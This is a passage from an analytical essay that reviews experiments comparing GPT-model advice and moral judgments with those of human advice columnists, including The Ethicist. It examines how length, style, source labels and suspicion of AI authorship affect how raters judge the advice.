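Howe planned to equalise the lengths "on average", but according to the article, the two answers to a letter were rarely the same length. The columnists' answers varied a great deal (the published test implies a standard deviation of about 80 words). Every GPT-4 answer was supposed to be shorter than the columnist's, yet the average was a word longer, so GPT-4 must have broken the limit on some letters. Participants saw individual pairs, which can differ in length even when the averages match. If GPT-4 wrote 90 words against a columnist's 60 on one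 letter and 270 against 300 on another, the averages would be identical, but the first answer would be 50% longer than the columnist's and the second 10% shorter. Rerunning the analysis on the pairs in which ChatGPT wrote less would show whether this matters. In their later legal experiment, Yang and colleagues controlled length more tightly, asking the model to come within 2% of a target length for each answer.

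Answers of the same length can also differ in how much advice they contain. In the second survey, 77% of participants found ChatGPT's answer more complete, although its answers were not longer on average. ChatGPT may have covered more considerations, which would be an advantage in substance, or participants may have judged its answers more complete because they liked them overall.

One of the letters shows how much the answers can differ in ways other than length. A young marine biologist who studies dolphins in California had fallen in love with a man who was moving to the Rocky Mountains for work, and she thought it irrational to try a long-distance relationship. The columnist began "What the hell are you talking about?", reminded her that she had once thought herself incapable of love, and told her to try it for six months. GPT-4 called her situation incredibly challenging and suggested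 discussing a place where the couple could meet halfway, perhaps a coastal town near mountains. It added that they might have to put their careers first, and that whatever they chose should feel right for both of them.

Almost anyone would call GPT-4's answer more balanced and empathetic than the columnist's, but it is also vaguer. The columnist gives a verdict and argues for it from the biologist's own letter, saying that she was wrong about love once and so may be wrong again. GPT-4 offers options and leaves the choice to her. A rater who picks GPT-4's answer may be responding to its gentler tone, or may think that a stranger shouldn't tell the biologist what to do, which is a judgment about substance. Cutting GPT-4's answer to the columnist's length doesn't rule out either explanation.

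Four of the five questions also name qualities on which a polite, noncommittal answer is likely to do well. Nobody asked which answer was wiser, more honest or more specific to the letter. The World of Weird Things blog post *why chat bots seem to give better advice than miss manners* describes a contrast in the published answers similar to the one in the dolphin example. The columnists often got straight to the point, held strong opinions and sometimes scolded, while ChatGPT tended to open by acknowledging the question and was "far less opinionated". This is only one blogger's impression, but it suggests the dolphin letter is not unusual.

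Columnists have a reason to write this way. Their answers have to entertain thousands of readers who do not have the problem, and a joke about dolphins serves those readers better than it serves the biologist. Beating columnists on empathy is therefore weaker evidence than beating people whose only aim is to help the person asking. The ten columns also vary, from comic ones to The Ethicist, and with five letters from each the survey cannot say much about any of them. (In an experiment that used The Ethicist alone, participants chose ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time, according to Penn Today.)

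Still, the columnists' entertaining style cannot fully explain such results. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) used letters from a Swedish newspaper column in which psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists give mental health advice, often at more than 800 words. They gave GPT-4 twenty earlier columns and told it to imitate a professional psychologist writing for the column. Forty-three clinicians, mostly psychologists, rated GPT-4's answers higher on emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5) and about equal on scientific quality, though the study fell short of its planned 64 raters and could have missed small differences. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) asked 13 experts, nine of them with a background in couple therapy, to answer couples' problems, and told them they were competing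 with ChatGPT. About 830 participants generally rated GPT-4's replies higher on the principles of good therapy. Hatch's group suggest that word choice and emotional tone may account for the difference, which is close to a style explanation, but they set no limit on length.

The second survey also does not show that length is harmless in advice generally. In *When AI Gives Advice*, 49 people with jobs such as teaching, coaching and counselling ranked four versions of advice on self-discipline. Two versions started from the same popular Reddit comments, which averaged 113 words. For one, a model filled gaps in the comments, which raised the average to 317 words. For the other, it revised the comments in line with earlier raters' suggestions and kept them to about 120 words. The raters ranked the long version best of the four overall and the short one worst. The added words contained added advice,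 so this is not a pure effect of length either. The preference for the long version was also evidently not very stable, because it fell to third place, behind two versions that began as GPT-4o's own answers, when the same raters considered which advice would do most good over several months.

### Preferring the text and wanting a person

In the second survey, 73% of participants judged ChatGPT's answer better and 85% wanted a human to answer their own question, so at least 57% must have done both. These preferences are compatible because the two questions measure different things. Participants judged the answers without knowing who wrote them, but chose who should answer their own question before any answer existed.

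Many participants probably saw no conflict, because they did not know which answer they had chosen. Since 73% preferred ChatGPT's answer and only 49% identified it, at least a fifth of the participants must have preferred it while believing that a person wrote it. They would have good reason to ask for a human next time. Howe and colleagues similarly suggest that participants might have been more willing to consult ChatGPT if they had learned which answer it wrote. The Swedish clinicians guessed the source no better than chance, but in 93.55% of cases they preferred the answer they believed was the expert's. We cannot tell from the data whether they assumed that the better answer came from the expert or whether believing this made the answer seem better.

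Not knowing the source does not fully explain why people rate AI replies higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose repeatedly between a human and an AI, were told truthfully which was which, and then read a reply from the source they had picked. Across four studies they chose the human 57 to 62% of the time, but rated the replies they got from GPT-4o as more empathetic. That preference for humans is milder than the 77% and 85% in Howe's surveys, perhaps because people who choose twenty times sometimes pick the AI out of curiosity. The preference also varies by topic. On a scale from 0 (prefer AI) to 100 (prefer a human), participants in *Me vs. the machine* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025) averaged 46 for advice about technology and 81 for advice about relationships, the subject of many letters to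 advice columns.

Osborne and Bailey also measured how a label changes ratings of the same text. Participants rated the quality of ChatGPT's dating advice at 5.74 out of 7 when they believed another online worker had written it and at 5.41 when they knew that ChatGPT had. Without any label, a separate group had rated the same advice about a point above advice by online workers (6.02 against 4.98). Knowing the source therefore lowered the rating by 0.33 points, about a third of that lead. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, likewise found that people still preferred GPT-4's replies to those of trained crisis-line volunteers after learning who had written them.

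Whether blind ratings are the better measure depends on why people care about the source. If they just distrust machines, blind rating corrects for a prejudice. But a person asking for advice may reasonably want an adviser who has lived through something similar, or who will take responsibility if the advice goes badly. Raters can't judge either of these from two anonymous texts, even when the texts are the same length.

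## GPT models against The Ethicist column

Only five of the fifty letters in Howe and colleagues' surveys came from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah is a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, and his replies are reasoned arguments, which makes him harder for a language model to match than most advice columnists. Two research teams have tested GPT models against this column alone. A team at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had raters score the model's advice and Appiah's on several qualities, then compared the language of the two. A team at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania tried to remove differences in style beforehand by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate.

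### GPT-4o on fifty dilemmas

Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray posted their paper as a preprint in spring 2024 and published it in February 2025. It contains two studies, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* summarises. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by other Americans and by GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4. They found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often, though the differences were small. In the second, 900 raters judged advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, and they rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's for moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy. The two did not differ significantly on nuance. (*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) credits GPT-4o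 with both results, but only the second study used it.)

It is a little surprising that the study found no lead for GPT-4o on nuance. A general halo effect should have raised its nuance score along with the others, and raters who found its advice more thoughtful might be expected to find it more nuanced too. One possible reason is that "thoughtful" can also mean considerate, so a kind tone could raise the thoughtfulness score without making the reasoning seem subtler. But the margins were small on every measure, so GPT-4o may have had a slight lead on nuance that the study missed.

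Dillion's team found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive words than Appiah, which could explain some but not all of its higher ratings. The rest isn't necessarily due to substance, because these word counts don't measure how smoothly a text reads or how confident it sounds. Some moral vocabulary is also substance, since an adviser who mentions honesty or loyalty has raised a consideration that a rater may reasonably credit.

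Raters in both studies often recognised the AI's text, so the differences in writing were noticeable. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training period partly overlaps with the columns in the sample. If GPT-4o had already read some of Appiah's answers, it could have repeated his reasons in warmer prose, and its lead would tell us little about its own reasoning.

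In the preprint, Dillion's team wrote that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", a line quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite the published paper more cautiously, as evidence that a model can rival an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. The data support the cautious version, since the two studies measured only raters' impressions.

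### Asking GPT-4 to write like Appiah

The Wharton study *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) prompted a version of GPT-4 to imitate the style of Appiah's answers in The Ethicist. The model answered twenty dilemmas that the column published between May and August 2023. Its training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have seen the letters or Appiah's answers. Its standing instructions described an ethicist with "a very specific writing style" who writes three or four long paragraphs in the first person, and included one complete reply by Appiah, on a couple's plan to leave nothing to any child who marries outside the faith. The researchers revised these instructions repeatedly until the answers matched Appiah's in length and paragraphing, then kept a single answer to each dilemma.

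Appiah's replies averaged 343 words and GPT-4's averaged 323, so length gave GPT-4 no overall advantage. As in Howe's second survey, the lengths were similar only on average. The two replies in a pair could differ a good deal, because Appiah's varied much more in length (a standard deviation of 103 words, against 54 for GPT-4's).

Accounts of the prompt differ. Meincke and colleagues present the 2023 experiment as the pilot for their 2026 paper, with the same twenty dilemmas and numbers of choices. They describe one example reply and "minimal prompting otherwise", but don't mention the repeated revisions. In an interview with the magazine Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke described a prompt meant to stop GPT-4 from simply mimicking the columnist. The printed instructions were to copy his style, so Meincke presumably meant Appiah's opinions. The main experiment of the 2026 paper reused the dilemmas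 and, it appears, the GPT-4 answers, so all the Wharton results seem to rest on one set of twenty machine-written texts.

Terwiesch and Meincke print one of GPT-4's imitations, an answer to a man who lives on a secret trust fund of $25,000 a month and wonders whether to tell his spouse, a hard-working doctor. GPT-4 writes that the situation "swirls around issues concerning honesty, perceived deception, and financial disclosure", and warns of "a chasm of mistrust". In the sample reply, Appiah answers the question of whether the inheritance plan is wise or decent with "I fear that it is neither." GPT-4's answer averages about 27 words a sentence and Appiah's about 19. Four of Appiah's sentences have fewer than ten words, and none of GPT-4's does.

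These are only two texts, on different problems, but they suggest that GPT-4 copied the format and the first-person voice much better than the prose. The researchers adjusted the prompt only to match the format and did not analyse the answers qualitatively, so they had no check on how similar the writing was. They also did not ask raters to guess which text came from a machine. Several experts and MBA students wrote that they suspected AI had produced some of the advice, and almost all the experts said it was hard to tell which.

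An example reply also conveys more than style. In the sample, Appiah consults a scholar, separates the question of wisdom from that of decency, and examines whether threatening to disinherit someone amounts to coercion. A model that copies this reasoning will give better reasons as well as write more like Appiah. Terwiesch told Scientific American that by looking over Appiah's shoulder, GPT-4 "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". Using imitation to control for style therefore makes the two texts more alike in substance too, so the effects of style and substance cannot be separated in the ratings.

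### Lay raters, MBA students and experts

Some raters saw one answer to each dilemma and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the more useful one. The raters were 100 people from Prolific, a class of Wharton MBA students, and a panel of 18 experts made up of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. The table gives the average scores from the 2023 report and the choices from the 2026 paper. Its last column gives a 95% interval, calculated from the published statistics, for GPT-4's share of the choices with a typical rater and dilemma.

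| Raters | Score for Appiah | Score for GPT-4 | Paired choices | Chose GPT-4 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5.05 | 5.06 | 517 | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 110 | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 263 | 51.3% | 43–60% |

(The 2023 report gives 311 of 517 choices, or 60.15%, for the Prolific raters. The later figure is three choices lower.)

GPT-4 and Appiah tied on the scale in every group. In the paired choices, GPT-4 won 57% overall, and its lead was statistically significant only among the Prolific raters. The two formats may have given different results because paired choices are more sensitive, but seeing two answers side by side also makes it easier to notice differences in style, such as one answer being smoother or gentler.

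The experts should be the hardest group to impress with good prose. They showed no preference for the philosopher, Appiah, but only eleven of them made paired choices. The interval for the share preferring GPT-4 runs from 34% to 75%, so experts could favour Appiah by two to one or GPT-4 by three to one. It also includes the Prolific raters' 59.6%, so the study can't show whether expertise changes the preference. Terwiesch and Meincke recruited the panel mostly through personal contacts and call its make-up "somewhat arbitrary".

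The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, commenting on both research programmes in Scientific American, objected to relying on crowds. He argued that someone reading quickly may have trouble accepting a conclusion that Appiah reached after long, earnest thought, and called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average casual judgment of crowd workers is more reliable than Appiah's.

The timings in the 2023 report give this some support. Prolific raters in the paired version made about ten choices each and took a median of 29 minutes, which is less than three minutes a choice. The two answers to each dilemma totaled more than 650 words, which take nearly three minutes to read at an ordinary speed, without counting the reader's letter or any time to think. The experts spent nearly four minutes on each choice and the MBA students somewhat over four. GPT-4's share falls as the time per choice rises,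 from about 60% to 55% to 51%, as Marcus would expect. But this is weak evidence, because the three groups differ in many other ways and the differences between their shares could easily be chance.

Marcus's objection counts against treating GPT-4 as the better ethicist. It counts less against the Wharton team's claim, which was only that raters found the two kinds of advice about equally useful. Maier, whose research group found that language models favour inaction even more strongly than people do, makes a similar point in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, saying that a model's advice is not sounder just because people rate it slightly above an ethicist's.

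Averaging the scores creates another problem, as Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge. Advice that offers a new perspective may have to be eccentric, and eccentric advice gets low average scores. They suggest that two answers, one scoring 1 and the other 7, might help someone with a dilemma more than a single answer that everybody gives a 5, since people can easily ignore the bad one. They also suspect that training on human feedback made GPT-4 agreeable. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". Persuasiveness is largely a matter of style, but a cultural average is a kind of substance, since it consists of verdicts that most raters already accept. A preference for familiar verdicts would raise GPT-4's ratings even if its style were identical to Appiah's, and it would not mean that the advice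 was any better.

### With and without the source

The main experiment in the 2026 paper tested both whether people liked the advice and whether they would accept it. The journal approved the plan in advance, in September 2024. The team randomly assigned lay people from an online platform to three conditions, and 642 remained after exclusions. Each participant saw five of the twenty dilemmas.

| Condition | Participants | Choices for AI |
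|---|---|---|
| Dilemma only, choice of adviser | 219 | 27.4% |
| Both answers, sources named | 211 | 46.8% |
| Both answers, sources hidden | 212 | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that seeing good advice from an AI reduces people's aversion to it. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is weak evidence for this, because the question also changed. People who saw only the dilemma were asked whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, while those who saw the answers were asked which was more useful. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may partly explain the rise. As Howe's surveys suggested, someone can find a machine's text more useful and still want a person to reply.

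The comparison between named and hidden sources is cleaner because the texts and the question were the same. The AI's result fell by 6.9 percentage points when the sources were named. Participants also rated each answer from 1 to 7. Based on the published regression, GPT-4's answers averaged about 5.05 without labels and Appiah's 4.94. With labels, GPT-4's average fell to 4.90 and Appiah's rose to 5.18. The researchers call the effect algorithm aversion, but more of it seems to have come from higher ratings for the human expert than from lower ratings for the AI. Rating the expert higher is reasonable if participants believe that an expert's advice contains more careful thought than they can see in a few paragraphs.

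Even without labels, GPT-4's lead was small and depended heavily on the dilemma. The regression's estimate of how much the dilemmas differed implies that people choosing blind would pick GPT-4 about 69% of the time on a dilemma one standard deviation above the average and about 39% of the time on one equally far below it. With only twenty dilemmas, that much variation gives GPT-4's 53.7% share a margin of error of about seven points, so a different twenty letters could well have produced a tie or a small lead for Appiah.

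### Four dilemmas where the AI lost ground

Seeing the advice usually made people more willing to choose the AI. In four dilemmas it had the opposite effect, by more than sampling error would explain: participants who saw both answers, with the sources named, chose the AI less often than participants who saw only the dilemma. Going by the numbering in the 2023 report, the four questions were:

- whether early visitors to a beach can claim a spot by leaving their things there
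- whether a father paid the right reward for the return of a stolen bike, in circumstances he found intimidating
- whether to pay admission to a historical site that the Sons of Confederate Veterans own
- whether the chair of a college department may use ChatGPT for administrative work

Meincke and colleagues note that these dilemmas are less emotional than others in the set, such as those about infidelity. They also note that Appiah told these readers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

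If they are right, this is a rare sign in these experiments that raters can penalise a language model for being vague. In Howe's surveys, raters generally preferred the model, and the printed example was a vague answer about dolphins and mountains. The kind of problem may explain the difference. A person in love with someone who is moving away may want sympathy and room to decide, whereas a person who finds an abandoned beach towel wants to know whether it's all right to move it.

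The explanation is an after-the-fact reading of four cases in which emotion and clarity varied together. It is also unclear whether clarity here is style or substance. "Move the towel" sounds more confident than "consider what fairness requires of everyone on the beach", but it also contains a verdict that the other lacks. Only an experiment that varies confidence while keeping the verdict fixed could show whether participants wanted more confidence or a verdict.

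Some of the reversals may have a simpler explanation. People are probably more willing to consult a machine about beach etiquette than about an unfaithful husband, so the AI may have started with a higher share on these questions and had more room to drop. The question about ChatGPT is the most obvious case, because a participant might well think ChatGPT is the right adviser on how to use ChatGPT, then change their mind after reading its answer.

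*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also found that the choice of scenarios matters. In the study, 590 people compared answers from six language models with answers by people untrained in philosophy. On scenarios taken from earlier studies, no model did significantly worse than the humans on any of five aspects of moral reasoning. On new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than humans at picking out what mattered. Letters to The Ethicist are closer to the first kind, because their writers have already worked out what is troubling them and described it for a stranger. GPT-4's results against Appiah may therefore overstate how well it would advise people who cannot yet say what their problem is.

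### Whether imitation shrank the lead

Howe's second survey matched average length but did not ask GPT-4 to imitate anyone, and 74% of participants found GPT-4's answer more helpful than the columnist's. The Wharton team's blind lay raters found GPT-4's answer more useful 59.6% of the time in the pilot and 53.7% in the main study. We would expect this drop if imitation removed GPT-4's advantages in style.

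But the studies differed in more than imitation. Howe's team used letters from ten columns and asked each person about one letter, while the Wharton team used one column and asked each person about five or ten. The most obvious rival explanation is that Appiah gives better advice than the average columnist. Howe's study included five letters to The Ethicist, but people made only about forty choices on them, too few to test this.

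Dillion's results favour this rival explanation. GPT-4o's language differed measurably from Appiah's, and raters often recognised it as a machine's, so the styles were not closely matched, yet GPT-4o led him only slightly. The comparison isn't exact, because Dillion's raters scored several moral qualities and a later model wrote the advice. But a strong opponent can apparently shrink a model's lead without any imitation of style.

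GPT-4's share among blind lay raters also fell by six points between the Wharton pilot and the main study, although the dilemmas were the same and the texts apparently were too. The pilot had only fifty lay raters in the paired version, so chance could explain the fall. A six-point fall with apparently no change in the writing makes it harder to attribute a fourteen-point fall between two experiments to style when they also differ in so much else.

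To measure the effect of imitation, the researchers would have needed a second set of GPT-4 answers to the same letters, written without Appiah's example, and raters randomly assigned to one set or the other. Even that design would not have isolated the effect of style, because an example changes the reasons as well as the prose. Early in the paper, Meincke and colleagues write that keeping the style consistent allows a comparison "focusing on quality alone". They describe the study more accurately in the limitations, where they concede that participants judged the usefulness of the advice and its written delivery together, and that future research should separate good advice from smooth and persuasive writing.

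None of this shows that GPT-4's reasons were worse than Appiah's. Reasons can be checked against a list, without asking which text people like. For an existing benchmark, philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and Zhu and Lazar asked newer models to do the same. Checklists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained between 84% and 89% of what the philosophers had listed, as judged by another model. Those by Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, contained 81%, so the measure barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. When the three large models simply answered the dilemmas, they covered only 68% to 72% of the philosophers' points. Listing what matters is also easier than deciding what a particular person should do, which is what a reader who writes to Appiah wants to know.

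## Making AI moral judgments look human

The Wharton team asked GPT-4 to write like a professor of philosophy. Garcia and colleagues instead had a model rewrite AI-generated moral judgments to look like answers that ordinary people had typed into a survey. They also asked every rater to guess who had written each answer, so they could check whether people agree less with moral reasoning they suspect came from an AI. If so, style can affect ratings by revealing that an AI wrote a text, even when it doesn't make the text more pleasant to read.

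### Two models from 2022

The study appeared in *PLOS One* in August 2026, but the models it used, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, date from 2022. Both belong to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, according to an answer on Microsoft's support site, *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reported at the time that the newer one came out at the end of November 2022. OpenAI had announced that it would withdraw both on 4 January 2024, and the researchers collected their data between February and May of that year. They describe their results as a snapshot of that generation of models.

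Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained the older of the two models on human-written examples and highly scored model outputs. The newer one learned from a reward signal based on human graders' comparisons, so its training had already favoured text that raters like.

The 60 scenarios came from a set that the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2004. Some have no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Many of the others trade one life for several. In an "impersonal" dilemma, someone causes harm at a distance, such as by turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In a "personal" dilemma, the harm is hands-on, such as pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people, mostly in the UK, said whether each action was appropriate and explained why in their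 own words. The researchers also put each scenario to each model 30 times. They discarded answers without a clear yes or no, which left about 3,500 answers for comparing each model with people, half of them human.

### Guessing the source and agreeing with the answer

The researchers recruited 230 raters from Prolific, nine in ten of them in the UK, and divided them into three groups. Each group judged human answers alongside one kind of AI answer: the older model's, the newer model's or the rewritten AI text. Each rater saw about 46 answers and said whether a human or an AI had written each one, whether they agreed with its yes or no, and whether they agreed with its justification. The agreement score is the average of the last two responses, so it is 1 if the rater accepted both parts, 0.5 if they accepted one and 0 if they accepted neither.

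Style probably affects this score less than it affects a rating of trustworthiness or virtue, because half of the score concerns only a yes or no. A rater who thinks it is wrong to push someone off a bridge will reject a "yes" however well the justification is written. Guesses about the source had more chance to affect ratings than in most of the other experiments, because Garcia's team told raters from the start that an AI had written some of the answers and paid them five cents for each correct guess. In the first half of Aharoni's survey, by contrast, hardly any raters named AI as the source.

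Raters identified the source correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. How much they agreed with an answer depended on the kind of scenario. The table shows which answers they agreed with more and by how much (Cohen's d), first by actual author and then by the author they assumed.

| Scenarios | Models | By actual author | By believed author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | both | human, 0.58 | human, 0.67 |
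| Impersonal | both | human, 0.19 (not significant) | human, 0.31 |
| Personal | both | AI, 0.49 | human, 0.50 |
| Personal | older only | AI, 0.31 (not significant) | human, 0.84 |
| Personal | newer only | AI, 0.67 | human, 0.11 (not significant) |

Garcia and colleagues report no overall preference for human answers, but raters preferred the human answers on trivial questions and the AI's answers on the most troubling ones.

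The newer model may have had an advantage in personal dilemmas because more raters shared its verdict, rather than because of its prose. It endorsed hands-on sacrifice less often than the human participants did. Raters tended to disagree with justifications that contained words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", and to agree with those that contained "murder", which often appeared in statements that killing innocents is always wrong. Garcia's team suggest instead that people prefer deliberate reasoning when the stakes are high. They did not classify the answers by type of moral reasoning, so their results can't settle which explanation is right.

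### Cues that changed guesses but not agreement

The researchers checked whether an answer's length, whether it contained typos, and whether it used the first person predicted raters' guesses and their agreement. The effects on guesses are in the journal article, but the effects on agreement appear only in the preprint, *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024). All the figures below are Cohen's d.

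| Feature | Guess, older model | Guess, newer model | Agreement, older model | Agreement, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.25 | 1.80 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Typos | 0.58 | 1.41 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| First person | 1.04 | 1.68 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The effects on guesses are mostly very large, and none of the six effects on agreement is significant. For length and typos, the researchers also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favour no effect on agreement by a factor of six to eight. Raters took long answers, clean spelling and impersonal wording as signs of an AI. These signs were reliable here, because the models wrote longer answers, made fewer mistakes and used "I" less often than the people did.

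Raters can also rely on such cues when the cues are misleading. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, even though an AI can easily produce both. People may also judge by different cues than the ones they report. In *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* (2024), participants in all three studies said that "patterns in the text" pointed to an AI, but participants in only one said the same of length, which was the strongest of the three cues in Garcia's data.

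### What the rewriting changed

Garcia's team had the newer model rewrite each of the older model's justifications to make the AI's text harder to spot. The team told it to keep the meaning, use simple language, avoid abstract concepts, stay under 120 characters, make an occasional spelling mistake and imitate the phrasing and length of three real human answers. The newer model made too many mistakes, so the researchers corrected about a fifth of them. The rewritten answers then matched the human ones in average length and number of typos.

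Raters found the rewritten text much harder to identify. Their accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Length no longer affected their guesses, but use of the first person, which the researchers had not tried to match, still did (d = 1.09).

The effect on agreement is less clear, and the researchers describe it in conflicting ways. They report that the rewriting made raters more neutral in personal dilemmas, which they say "probably indicates" that linguistic quality influences whether people accept a moral judgment. But in their introduction they say that acceptance depends on guesses about the source, not directly on linguistic quality. In the preprint they had concluded that the rewriting left the gap in agreement unchanged.

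The claim that the rewriting made raters neutral is weak, because they had no significant preference for the older model's text in personal dilemmas even before it was rewritten (d = 0.31). They clearly preferred the newer model's text, but the researchers did not rewrite it. The published effect sizes also exaggerate the change, because those for the original texts are about 1.4 times as large as the t-values imply, while the one for the rewritten text (d = 0.10) is not inflated. Dividing each t-value by the square root of the number of raters gives comparable effect sizes of 0.48 for the newer model, 0.22 for the older model and 0.11 for the rewritten text.

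The evidence for an effect is a test across all three groups of raters, which was significant in personal dilemmas (F = 7.32, p < 0.001). This test shows that at least two of the groups differ, but not which ones. The widest gap is between the newer model's text and the rewritten text of the older model, which differ in their verdicts as well as their style.

A direct test would compare the older model's answers before and after rewriting. The researchers report this comparison for believed authorship, where the difference was not significant, but not for actual authorship. The published t-values allow a rough estimate, assuming that ratings varied about equally within the two groups. If both groups leaned towards the AI, the difference is only about 0.7 standard errors. If the raters who saw the rewritten text leaned slightly towards the humans, it is about 2 standard errors. The tables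 omit the direction, but the three-group result fits the second case better. A difference of 2 standard errors would be borderline for a single planned test and not significant after correcting for pairwise comparisons among three groups.

The preprint reached a different conclusion from the same raters because the researchers combined all the scenario types, and found no significant difference between the groups (F = 2.55, p = 0.07). In the published version they tested each type separately and found a difference only for personal dilemmas. They had not preregistered either analysis. The difference for personal dilemmas would remain significant after correcting for testing three types, so the groups probably do differ, but this doesn't show that rewriting caused the difference.

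### Suspicion as a second route for style

Whatever effect the rewriting had, raters in every group agreed less, on average, with answers they attributed to an AI. Style can therefore affect ratings in two ways. A long, tidy, impersonal answer may impress a rater directly, but it may also make the rater suspect an AI and judge the answer more harshly. The researchers compare this lower agreement to the way people favour members of their own group, which can happen as soon as they sort others into "us" and "them".

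The data on guesses cannot show that suspicion causes disagreement. In the preprint, Garcia's team suggest that people may instead agree with a judgment first, and then credit it to a human because they would be uncomfortable preferring an AI's. Some features of an answer could also affect both whether raters agree with it and whether they think an AI wrote it. Raters took cost-benefit language as a sign of an AI, and they also tended to reject arguments that used it. Someone who dislikes the idea of killing one patient to save five might disagree with an answer that endorses it and also think the answer sounds like a machine, without either reaction causing the other.

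Chen and colleagues examined the same problem in art. They reanalysed an online test in which 9,152 people judged whether each of about 50 pictures was human-made and named their favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human the picture looked to everyone and how often the person answered "human". The effect also appeared among people who admire AI art, although it was smaller (17 points, against 25 among those who most disliked AI art), so a dislike of AI alone does not explain it. This suggests that some people believe a person made a work because they like it. Chen's group also reanalysed a poetry experiment in which readers rated each poem before guessing whether a person or an AI wrote it. Readers were again more likely to judge a poem human-made if they had rated it higher, even though the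 AI poems had higher ratings overall.

Experiments that assign labels at random avoid this problem, because the researcher decides what the rater believes, but their results vary. In Osborne and Bailey's experiment, the ChatGPT label lowered the dating advice's ratings for quality, effectiveness (d = 0.45) and authenticity (d = 0.59). Naming the sources also somewhat reduced support for GPT-4 in the Wharton experiment. But *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) found that people who knew an adviser was an AI thought it less competent without thinking less of its recommendations. In *Know Your Author* (2026), 254 people read a very short story with a human label, an AI label or no label, and the labels had no reliable effect on how much they enjoyed the story or how creative they found it.

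In some settings, people probably rate advice lower by a small to moderate amount when they believe an AI wrote it. Suspecting this may have less effect than being told by a label, because the rater is less sure.

### How two effects can cancel out

If suspicion lowers agreement, the gap in agreement between AI and human answers has two parts:

gap = direct effect − (2p − 1) × penalty

The direct effect includes every way the AI's text changes agreement, such as through its style and reasons, except by making raters suspect that an AI wrote it. The penalty is how much agreement falls when a rater thinks an AI wrote the answer, and p is the share of correct guesses about the source. When half the answers come from an AI, 2p − 1 is the share of AI answers that raters attribute to an AI minus the share of human answers they wrongly attribute to one. It is 0 when raters guess at random, because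 they suspect both kinds of answer equally often, and 1 when they always guess correctly.

Suppose that polished prose raises agreement with the AI's answers by 4 percentage points, and that suspecting an answer came from an AI lowers agreement with it by 10. If raters guess correctly 71% of the time, as they did with the newer model, they suspect 71% of the AI's answers and 29% of the human ones. Suspicion then lowers agreement with the AI's answers by 0.42 × 10 = 4.2 points more than it does for the human answers. The net gap is −0.2 points, so a researcher would see almost no preference, although polish and suspicion both had sizeable effects.

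Now suppose that rewriting halves the benefit of the polish to 2 points and reduces correct guesses to 58%. Suspicion now takes away 1.6 points, so the gap is 0.4. The researcher would see almost no preference before or after the rewriting, and might conclude that style doesn't matter. These penalties are invented, because Garcia and colleagues report standardised differences rather than percentage points, but the example shows why an unchanged gap is weak evidence that style has no effect. The lack of a link between length and agreement is weak evidence for the same reason, since a longer answer could both impress raters and make them suspicious.

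The formula also shows that suspicion can be ignored when 2p − 1 is about zero, as in Howe's second survey, where 49% of participants identified ChatGPT's answer. Suspicion may have changed some people's choices there, but it could not have given either side much of an advantage overall.

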